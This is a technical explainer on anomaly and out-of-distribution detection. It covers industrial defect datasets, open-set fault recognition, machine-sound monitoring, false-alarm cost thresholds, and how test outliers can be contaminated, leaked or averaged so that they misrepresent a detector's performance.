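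The replacement dataset, MVTec AD 2, has eight new inspection tasks and more than 8,000 images. It includes transparent and overlapping objects, very small defects and products whose normal appearance varies a lot. The leading methods had an average AU-PRO below 60% when the dataset was released. AU-PRO measures how well a method outlines defects, which is harder than detecting that an image contains one, so this figure is not comparable with PatchCore's image-level AUROC of 0.996.

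The new dataset can also be used to test how well training images cover the target class. MVTec, the company that publishes it, took the test images under various lighting conditions, some of which may be absent from the training images. A patch memory built from the training images may therefore contain nothing similar to a good product under new lighting.

Other successors are harder in different ways. *Real-IAD* (2024) has 150,000 images of 30 objects, photographed from several angles. MVTec LOCO, with 3,644 images, includes "logical" defects, such as a missing or misplaced object. These are difficult for a patch memory because every patch can look normal by itself. If a box that should contain two bottles contains three, patches of the third bottle may match the stored patches perfectly.

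### Training on defects already found

A factory that has been running for a while has some defects on file. In open-set supervised anomaly detection, a detector learns from many normal examples and a few known defects, and then has to find both known and new types. Ding, Pang and Shen (2022), in *Catching Both Gray and Black Swans*, set up two tests for this:

- In the general test, the training defects are a random sample of all defects, and the remaining defects go into the test set.
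- In the hard test, the training defects all come from one type, and the test set contains only the other types.

The table gives the AUROC with ten training defects for two datasets, one of woven fabric and one of solar cells:

| Detector | Fabric, general | Fabric, unseen types | Solar cells, general | Solar cells, unseen types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDAD (no defects in training) | 0.576 | 0.580 | 0.744 | 0.737 |
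| DevNet | 0.887 | 0.683 | 0.846 | 0.702 |
| DRA (2022) | 0.893 | 0.733 | 0.845 | 0.766 |
| DPDL (2025) | 0.975 | 0.798 | 0.937 | 0.818 |
| MPFM (2026) | 0.992 | 0.816 | 0.962 | 0.832 |

The general columns only approximate performance on seen types. The fabric has 12 types of defect, for example, so ten training defects leave out at least two.

DevNet learns only from normal images and known defects. Ding and colleagues' DRA also trains on artificial defects, made by pasting part of an image elsewhere, and on the differences between each image and the average of a few normal ones. The two newest methods, from *Distribution Prototype Diffusion Learning for Open-set Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2025) and *Mixture Prototype Flow Matching for Open-Set Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2026), map the features of normal images to a set of bell curves and push known defects away from those curves.

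Progress on unseen types has been much slower. From DRA to MPFM, the share of normal–defective fabric pairs ranked in the wrong order (1 − AUROC) fell from 10.7% to 0.8% in the general test, but only from 26.7% to 18.4% on unseen types. Extra training examples also improve detection of seen types more than unseen ones. Going from one training defect to ten raised MPFM's AUROC on fabric from 0.854 to 0.992 in the general test and from 0.772 to 0.816 on unseen types. Part of this difference arises because the ten training defects in the unseen-type test are all of one type and so less varied.

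Known defects can also do harm, as Ye and colleagues found with radio signals and clothing. On unseen solar cell defects, DevNet did worse than KDAD. The two "types" here are defects on two kinds of silicon cell, and the harm went in one direction only:

| Defects in training | Defects in test | KDAD | DevNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monocrystalline cells | Polycrystalline cells | 0.796 | 0.599 |
| Polycrystalline cells | Monocrystalline cells | 0.679 | 0.804 |

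The choice of training defect mattered on carpets too. DevNet had an AUROC of 0.972 on the other carpet defects after training on stray threads, but 0.767 after training on colour stains. KDAD scored 0.750 and 0.787 on the same two test sets, so a harder test set does not explain DevNet's lower score. A factory cannot choose which defects occur first, and it would not know how well a detector trained on them would find other kinds.

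### How much do known defects add?

KDAD is a weak baseline for measuring how much known defects help. Across all of MVTec AD, its AUROC is 0.861, compared with 0.982 for MPFM with ten known defects, but PatchCore reached up to 0.996 without any. The networks, image sizes and test sets differ, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it suggests that a better model of normal products can improve detection more than ten known defects do.

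Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Set Supervised 3D Anomaly Detection*, made a more controlled comparison. They scanned screws, washers, pins and other parts from production lines, 2,400 scans in all, with five types of defect. (The text mentions 20 kinds of part, but the totals and results fit 15.) On average, a defect affected only 1.2% of the points in a scan. They built up their detector in stages and tested it on unseen types of defect:

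| Training data and method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Normal parts only | 0.831 |
| Known defects added | 0.832 |
| Simulated defects added | 0.832 |
| Stored defect features that resemble normal ones removed | 0.844 |

The gain from known defects was smaller than the variation between runs. Increasing the known defects from five to ten per class lowered the full method's AUROC to 0.827, although the method got better at locating defects.

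The scoring formula may be one reason for the small gain. For each point, the detector calculates

score = (1 − 0.3 × s_A) × s_N

where s_N is a distance to the nearest stored normal feature and s_A is a distance to the nearest stored defect feature. Suppose two defects both have an s_N of 0.5. One resembles a known scratch and has an s_A of 0.2, so its score is 0.47. The other is unlike any known defect and has an s_A of 1, so its score is 0.35. With a threshold of 0.4, the detector would miss the second defect because it is new.

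### Listening to machines

Microphones and vibration sensors can monitor a machine while it runs. A typical detector splits recordings of a healthy machine into short clips and calculates the strength of each frequency in each clip. It then fits a one-class model, such as an autoencoder or Deep SVDD, and sets a threshold using other clips of the healthy machine.

Averaging over a recording can hide a brief fault, such as a bearing that knocks for a tenth of a second in a ten-second clip. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) illustrates a similar problem with sequences of two items, each with two features. Normal sequences contain items near (1, 1) and (−1, −1), while outliers contain items near (−1, 1) and (1, −1), so both kinds average to about (0, 0). The paper's method learns which items to give more weight. In tests on text, it reduced the average miss rate on unfamiliar documents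 from 27.8% to 4.7%.

A change of speed can make a healthy machine sound unfamiliar. A gear with 20 teeth produces a tone at 20 times the shaft speed, which is 600 Hz at 30 revolutions per second and 500 Hz at 25. If every training clip came from the higher speed, the 500 Hz tone could trigger a false alarm. The signs of a fault move too. When a bearing's outer ring is damaged, each passing ball strikes the damage, and in the simplest case

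impacts per second = (n/2) × (1 − d/D) × shaft speed

Here n is the number of balls, d is their diameter, and D is the diameter of the circle through their centres. With nine balls and a d/D of 0.2, there are 3.6 impacts per revolution, or 108 per second at the higher speed and 90 at the lower.

Engineers can correct for changes in shaft speed by measuring frequencies as multiples of that speed, so that the gear's tone is always at 20 and the impacts are always at 3.6. But this does not correct for load, which changes how loud each tone is, or for the machine's housing, which resonates at fixed frequencies.

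Collecting healthy recordings at every load reduces false alarms but can increase misses. Suppose a healthy pump vibrates at 2 mm/s when idling and 6 mm/s at full load. A detector trained on both would accept 6 mm/s at any load, even from an idling pump with a damaged bearing. Ruff and colleagues call this a contextual anomaly, a value that is abnormal only under certain conditions. Detecting it requires modelling p(x | t), the density of readings x given the load t, which takes a record of the load and enough healthy data at each level.

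The DCASE challenge, an annual competition in sound recognition, includes a fault detection task. In 2023, the training data for each type of machine had 990 healthy clips recorded under one set of conditions and ten recorded under another. A detector that accepted 95% of these 1,000 clips could reject all ten from the second set and only 40 from the first. If the machine then switched permanently to the second set of conditions, every healthy clip could trigger an alarm.

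### Known and unknown faults in a chemical plant

Operators of a process plant need to identify a fault as well as detect it, because a sticking valve and a contaminated feed require different responses. Faults that are not in the training data can also occur, so this is an open-set recognition problem.

Researchers often study faults that are missing from the training data with the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that engineers at Eastman Chemical published in 1993. It has 41 measurements, 12 variables that the control system can adjust, and 20 faults that a user can switch on, five of which have undisclosed causes. Because simulated faults are easy to produce, a researcher can, for example, train a classifier on normal operation and 15 faults, then test it on the other five. The classifier can label each held-out fault as normal operation, a known fault or an unknown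 fault. Only "unknown fault" is correct, but labeling it as a known fault still alerts the operators.

The difficulty depends on which faults the researcher holds out. Three of the faults affect the reactor's cooling water: a sudden change in its temperature, random variation in its temperature, and a sticking valve. If the first two are in the training data, the third is a near outlier, and the classifier may well mistake it for one of them. Holding out all three removes the most similar faults from the training data.

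The plant's controllers can also hide a fault. If the cooling water arrives too warm, the controller opens the valve further until the reactor returns to its set temperature. The temperature then looks normal, and the main sign of trouble is that the valve is more open than usual for those conditions. Process engineers therefore monitor how measurements vary together, often with the same principal component model as SIMCA. They call its two distances T² and the squared prediction error. Three of the 20 faults disturb the measurements so little that standard methods rarely detect them, even though researchers have known about them for decades.

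When a classifier has to reject new faults, the choice of score can matter a great deal. Lunardi, Shrestha and Andreoni (2026), in *Learning Hyperspherical Time–Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compared scores on a large archive of time series, such as heart signals and body movements. For the same classifier, they measured the following on near outliers:

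| Score | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 0.54 | 67% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.92 | 16% |

Lunardi and colleagues took their outliers from other datasets, so the distance may partly reflect differences in sensors or processing. They chose this design because holding out classes within one dataset assumes that the sensors never change, which understates the shifts that occur in practice. But in a plant, the same sensors usually record both new and earlier faults. Holding out faults from the same plant is therefore a more relevant test for detecting new ones, and the Mahalanobis score might do less well on it.

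### What false alarms and misses cost

| Case | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss | Another chance to detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a product | Checking or scrapping one good item | A defective item may reach a customer | Usually not |
| Sound of a machine | A technician's visit, or an unnecessary stop | The machine may break down | Yes, with the next recording |
| Readings from a plant | Lost production, and operators who start to ignore alarms | Equipment damage or a chemical release | Yes, but perhaps not for long |

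If an engineer knew the probability that an input was an outlier, the cheapest rule would be to raise an alarm whenever

P(outlier | x) > cost of false alarm / (cost of false alarm + cost of miss)

Suppose checking a part costs $2 and shipping a defective one costs $200. Checking is worthwhile if the probability of a defect is above about 1%. If stopping a plant costs $20,000 and a missed fault costs $200,000, stopping is worthwhile if the probability of a fault is above about 9%. For new types of fault, nobody knows this probability. A practical alternative is to start from the number of false alarms the staff can handle. If inspectors have time to recheck 20 good parts out of 5,000, the false alarm rate can be as high as 0.4%.

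A detector that checks a machine every minute with a false alarm rate of 1% raises about 14 false alarms a day. Requiring three alarms in a row would reduce this to about one every two years if the errors were independent, but real errors are correlated because a change of load can affect readings for hours. Repeated readings also help to catch faults that the detector misses by chance, but not faults whose readings it always classifies as normal.

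### Combining a one-class stage with a fault classifier

Known faults become more useful as they accumulate, but a method designed for a handful of examples may not make the most of them. Yao, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Weak Supervision in Anomaly Detection*, compared 36 methods on 61 datasets, most of them from outside industry. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve on tabular data for DevNet and for CatBoost, a general-purpose classifier based on decision trees:

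| Share of training anomalies with labels | DevNet | CatBoost |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.555 | 0.521 |
| 10% | 0.666 | 0.715 |
| 50% | 0.713 | 0.842 |
| 100% | 0.722 | 0.883 |

The specialized methods also performed worse than general classifiers when the test anomalies differed from those in training, so their advantage with few labels did not extend to detecting new kinds of anomalies.

Many plants use a one-class model of normal operation to raise the alarm, then a classifier of known faults to suggest a cause. If the readings match no known fault well, the system reports an unknown fault and an engineer investigates. Each stage uses data that the plant can collect. Engineers can also add a newly discovered fault to the classifier without changing the model of normal operation, which avoids the risk of making other faults harder to detect.

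If a classifier receives only the inputs that a one-class model rejects, it cannot catch faults that the one-class model accepts as normal. Suppose 900 faults are of known types and 100 are new. The one-class model detects 90% of both groups, with a false alarm rate of 2%. The classifier detects 99% of the known faults but only 40% of the new ones, with a false alarm rate of 1%.

| Arrangement | Known faults missed | New faults missed | False alarm rate |
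|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 9 | 60 | 1% |
| One-class model, then classifier | 90 | 10 | 2% |
| Both in parallel, alarm if either reacts | about 1 | 6 | up to 3% |

The bottom row assumes that the two models miss faults independently, which is optimistic because a subtle fault is hard for both. On these figures, the classifier alone misses 69 faults, compared with 100 for the two stages in sequence. The sequence is the better choice if new faults are more common than in this example or do much more damage. Running both models in parallel misses the fewest faults, and is worthwhile if the plant can tolerate the extra false alarms.

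## Testing a detector when the test outliers are also a sample

A factory can only estimate how many defects its detector will miss by testing it on defects that someone has already found, made or borrowed. A test set therefore has the same coverage problem as a training set. For example, the SVM in the solvent experiment looked accurate until Glavin and Madden added unfamiliar substances to the test.

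### Zero misses in 300

Suppose a detector catches all 300 outliers in a test. If its true miss rate on outliers from that source were m, the chance of this result would be (1 − m)^300, which is 5% when m is about 1%. The tester can therefore be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 1%. One miss among the 300 would raise this limit to about 1.6%. With no misses among n outliers, the limit is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule for n above 30 to surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications.

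The calculation assumes that the 300 outliers are independent draws from the source. If they are 300 photographs of the same scratch, the test is little better than a test on one outlier. In the seizure study by Bakhtiarvand and colleagues, the test data for one seizure type averaged 28 short recordings, all from only three patients.

The rule gives no information about other sources. Suppose 80% of future defects are scratches like the 300 in the test, and 20% are cracks, which the test did not include. The overall miss rate could be as high as 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 100% = 20.8%. Testing another 3,000 scratches would lower this limit only to about 20.1%.

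Applying the rule to kinds of outlier would require a random sample of all the kinds that will occur. A detector that caught all 60 kinds in such a sample would probably miss fewer than 5% of kinds. But there is no list of future kinds to draw from. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein chose 64 outlier classes for an image benchmark in *In or Out?* (2023), and acknowledged that there is "no way to randomly sample" the concepts a classifier might encounter in use.

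### Held-out classes and borrowed datasets

One common protocol is to train a detector on some classes of a dataset and use the rest as outliers, as with the held-out defect types in factory inspection. All the images usually come from the same source, so the detector cannot succeed just by recognizing a different camera. But according to *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark for outlier detection, dividing one dataset leaves fewer target and outlier classes, which makes the test less like real use.

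The other common protocol treats a whole dataset as the target and takes outliers from other datasets. This allows much larger tests, but the datasets may also differ in style. Benchmarks therefore often report near and far outliers separately. When CIFAR-100 is the target in *OpenOOD* (2022), the near outliers come from CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, and the far ones include textures, handwritten digits and house numbers.

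The boundary between near and far depends on the benchmark. Lunardi and colleagues call a time series near if it comes from the same type of measurement as the target, such as another set of heart recordings. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) adds "extreme" and "synthetic" groups. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) proposes near, far and "farther" groups for systems that locate objects in images. It also points out that the usual measures for these systems cannot account for unfamiliar objects that the system ignores.

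### Targets among the test outliers

Borrowed outliers sometimes belong to the target class. Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 random images from each of several collections that researchers use as outliers for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. These are some of the results, leaving out unclear images:

| Collection | Images that show a target class |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
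| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some classes overlap, such as "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet. Other images happen to show a target object. The "striped" class in Textures, for example, often shows zebras, which are an ImageNet class. This may partly explain why the logit scores did no better than chance on striped patterns in the tests by Li and colleagues.

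Contamination makes detectors look worse than they are. With the threshold set to accept 95% of targets, a perfect detector would accept about 0.595 × 95% = 57% of the Places images, and the test would count them all as misses. This can lower the scores of better classifiers more. In one photograph of a flying fox, a vision transformer recognized the oranges in the background, so the test counted a miss. A weaker network predicted "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, so the test counted the image as correctly rejected.

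The remedy is to check every image by hand. Bitterwolf and colleagues did this for the 5,879 images in their benchmark, NINCO. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes a larger hand-curated collection, ImageNet-OOD, with 31,807 images from 637 classes.

A test can also go wrong if the outlier class was in the training data. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) describes a test on scanned documents in which memos were the outliers. The classifier had been trained on memos, and memos were also among the examples that defined "normal" for the detector. The AUROC was 0.326, well below chance, and rose to 0.911 after Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the classifier.

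Balachandran proposes a check that does not require retraining the classifier. A leak is likely if a simple classifier trained with labels separates the supposed outliers almost perfectly, but every detector trained without those labels has an AUROC below 0.65. In a controlled trial, this check flagged 18 of 20 leaked test sets and one of 32 clean ones. It also flagged one of 24 standard benchmark pairs, CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as outliers. That pair is hard but not leaked, so a flag is a reason to inspect the data but does not prove a leak.

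### How a test can make a detector look too good

**Overlap with training data.** If the stand-ins and the test outliers come from the same dataset, a detector can learn that dataset's peculiarities. *OpenOOD v1.5* keeps the outliers for training, tuning and testing separate. Lunardi and colleagues go further and draw the training and test outliers from complementary groups, training with far outliers when testing on near ones and vice versa. On series with several measurements, far stand-ins reduced the miss rate on near outliers from 6.1% to 4.9%. Near stand-ins, which were fewer and less varied, increased the miss rate on far outliers from 3.3% to 4.2%.

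Pretraining data are harder to keep separate from the test outliers. *One Model, Many Behaviors* compares 56 versions of ResNet-50, all trained only on ImageNet so that the training data would not include the test outliers. Zhang and colleagues used NINCO for their one-class experiments because its images contain none of the classes that their pretrained network had learned.

The effect of overlap between pretraining data and test outliers is unclear. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K, which includes the ImageNet-OOD images, seemed to help networks detect them as outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues looked for a similar advantage on NINCO classes that also appear in ImageNet-21K, but found no substantial difference. This may be because most NINCO images come from elsewhere, so pretraining covered some of the same classes but few of the same photographs.

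Tuning a detector on the test outliers can inflate its measured AUROC. Suppose a researcher tries 20 settings that all have a true AUROC of 0.70, and each measurement has an independent random error of about 0.03. The best of the 20 results will be about 0.76 on average, although no setting is better than the others. A user who has no outliers also could not choose a setting this way.

When training stops is also a setting. Zhang and colleagues report the best result each rival method reached during training. One method's detection improved slightly and then deteriorated rapidly, so a user who stopped at another point could get much worse results. Bakhtiarvand and colleagues avoided a similar problem with the threshold by setting it to reject 5% of known seizure recordings from a separate group of patients, which required no outliers and no data from the test patients.

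A detector can also do well by recognizing where a photograph came from, as may have happened with Shah's apple leaves. A tester can check for this by adding photographs of familiar kinds of leaves from another orchard. If the detector rejects those about as often as it rejects flowers, it is probably responding to the source of the photograph.

### Averages that hide a failing class

The detector with the lowest average miss rate on NINCO combined a vision transformer with the Mahalanobis score. It missed 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which it tended to confuse with sea lions, and 84% of donuts, which it confused with bagels. The fur seals add only about 1.5 percentage points to the average over 64 classes. A network trained on more classes labelled 92% of the fur seals correctly, so the photographs contained enough information to identify them.

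Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend publishing the result for every outlier class. They also provide 17 "unit tests", sets of simple artificial images that any good detector should reject, and suggest counting a miss rate above 10% as a failure. The tests include plain black, white and grey images, which a broken or covered camera might produce. With the Mahalanobis score, the vision transformer rejected all of these plain images, but another pretrained network, ConvNeXt, accepted them all. ConvNeXt did reject them all when the score was its highest class probability, which performs worse on most natural photographs.

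Averages can also hide differences between people. The detectors in the seizure study rejected almost no recordings of the held-out seizure type for most patients, but rejected many for a few patients.

### The invisible gorilla effect

In a psychology experiment, people counted basketball passes between players in white shirts, and many failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit walking through the scene. Later studies found that people are more likely to notice an unexpected object if it resembles what they are watching. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in outlier detectors.

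Anthony and colleagues trained networks to classify skin lesions as benign or malignant, using 25,266 photographs without ink marks, rulers or colour charts. The test outliers were 2,358 photographs with ink and 8,964 with colour charts. These are changes in appearance rather than new classes, but they matter to users because purple ink reduced the classifier's accuracy by 20 percentage points. The team also tested detectors on ink marks on pills and metal nuts. In all, they labelled 11,355 images by the colour of the mark or chart and compared 40 detection methods, using 3,795 combinations of settings.

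Most methods were better at detecting marks whose colour resembled the object that the classifier had learned to examine. The table gives the AUROC for the nearest-neighbour score:

| Outliers | Similar colour | Different colour |
|---|---|---|
| Ink on skin | 0.856 | 0.701 |
| Colour charts | 0.913 | 0.906 |
| Colour charts, digitally recoloured | 0.890 | 0.859 |
| Ink on pills | 0.933 | 0.862 |
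| Ink on metal nuts | 0.710 | 0.369 |

For skin, similar colours included red, and different ones included green and black. Red charts may have happened to appear in photographs that were easier for other reasons. To check this, Anthony and colleagues turned red, orange and yellow charts black and gave the others the average colour of a lesion, and the difference remained.

They also changed which features the classifier used. On chest X-rays, where the heart appears bright, bright squares were easier to detect than dark ones. After they darkened the hearts in the training images and retrained the network, dark squares became easier to detect.

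On the two sets of skin outliers, AUROC fell by an average of 7.1 percentage points for methods that use the network's internal features, but by 1.5 points for methods based mainly on its output. Many of the output-based methods had an AUROC of only about 0.6 on colour charts of any colour, so their smaller drop does not necessarily make them safer.

The drop is probably larger because colour varies a lot among normal images, and scores such as the Mahalanobis distance give less weight to directions with high variance. Removing the five most colour-sensitive directions reduced the difference for several methods. Anthony and colleagues identified those directions using colour charts and tested the correction on ink, so it was not fitted to the test outliers. But it still required examples of outliers in different colours. Varying the colours of the training images had inconsistent effects.

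The results for pills and nuts are based on only 18 and 16 outliers. The tables also report each method's results at its best setting, so a user would probably get lower figures. But the effect appeared across methods, datasets and three types of network, so overall similarity to the target class is an unreliable guide to how hard an outlier is to detect. Testing only with red ink would have overstated how well many of these detectors work on black ink.

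### Why most alarms can be false

AUROC, the false alarm rate and the miss rate do not depend on how common outliers are, but the share of alarms that are correct does. Suppose one input in 1,000 is an outlier, and a detector catches every outlier with a false alarm rate of 5%. Among 100,000 inputs, it flags all 100 outliers and 5% of the 99,900 targets, or 4,995. Only 100 of its 5,095 alarms, about 2%, are correct.

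In a test with equal numbers of targets and outliers, about 95% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. The detector may still be useful when only 2% are correct, since inspectors would have to check about 5,100 inputs instead of 100,000. But if they expected half the alarms to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to be about 0.1%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 independent targets with no false alarms, again by the 3/n rule.

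### What a test report should state

To judge coverage, a reader needs to know where the test outliers came from, why the testers chose them, and how many independent examples of each kind they used. The test report should give the miss rate for each kind, with its upper limit, and list any kinds that also appeared in training, pretraining or tuning. It should also state how the testers set the threshold, whether the targets and outliers came from the same source, and what share of inputs they expect to be outliers in deployment. If the testers have labelled deployment data, they can use a Good–Turing estimate of how many inputs will come from classes not yet seen.

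A factory might report that its detector missed none of 300 scratches from 300 different parts, so its miss rate on such scratches is probably below 1%. The detector missed 12 of 40 dents, or 30%. Engineers set the threshold on good parts from an earlier week, and the false alarm rate on 5,000 new good parts was 0.4%. They didn't use scratches or dents in training or tuning, and they photographed all the parts with the same camera. They had no cracked parts to test, so the miss rate for cracks is unknown.
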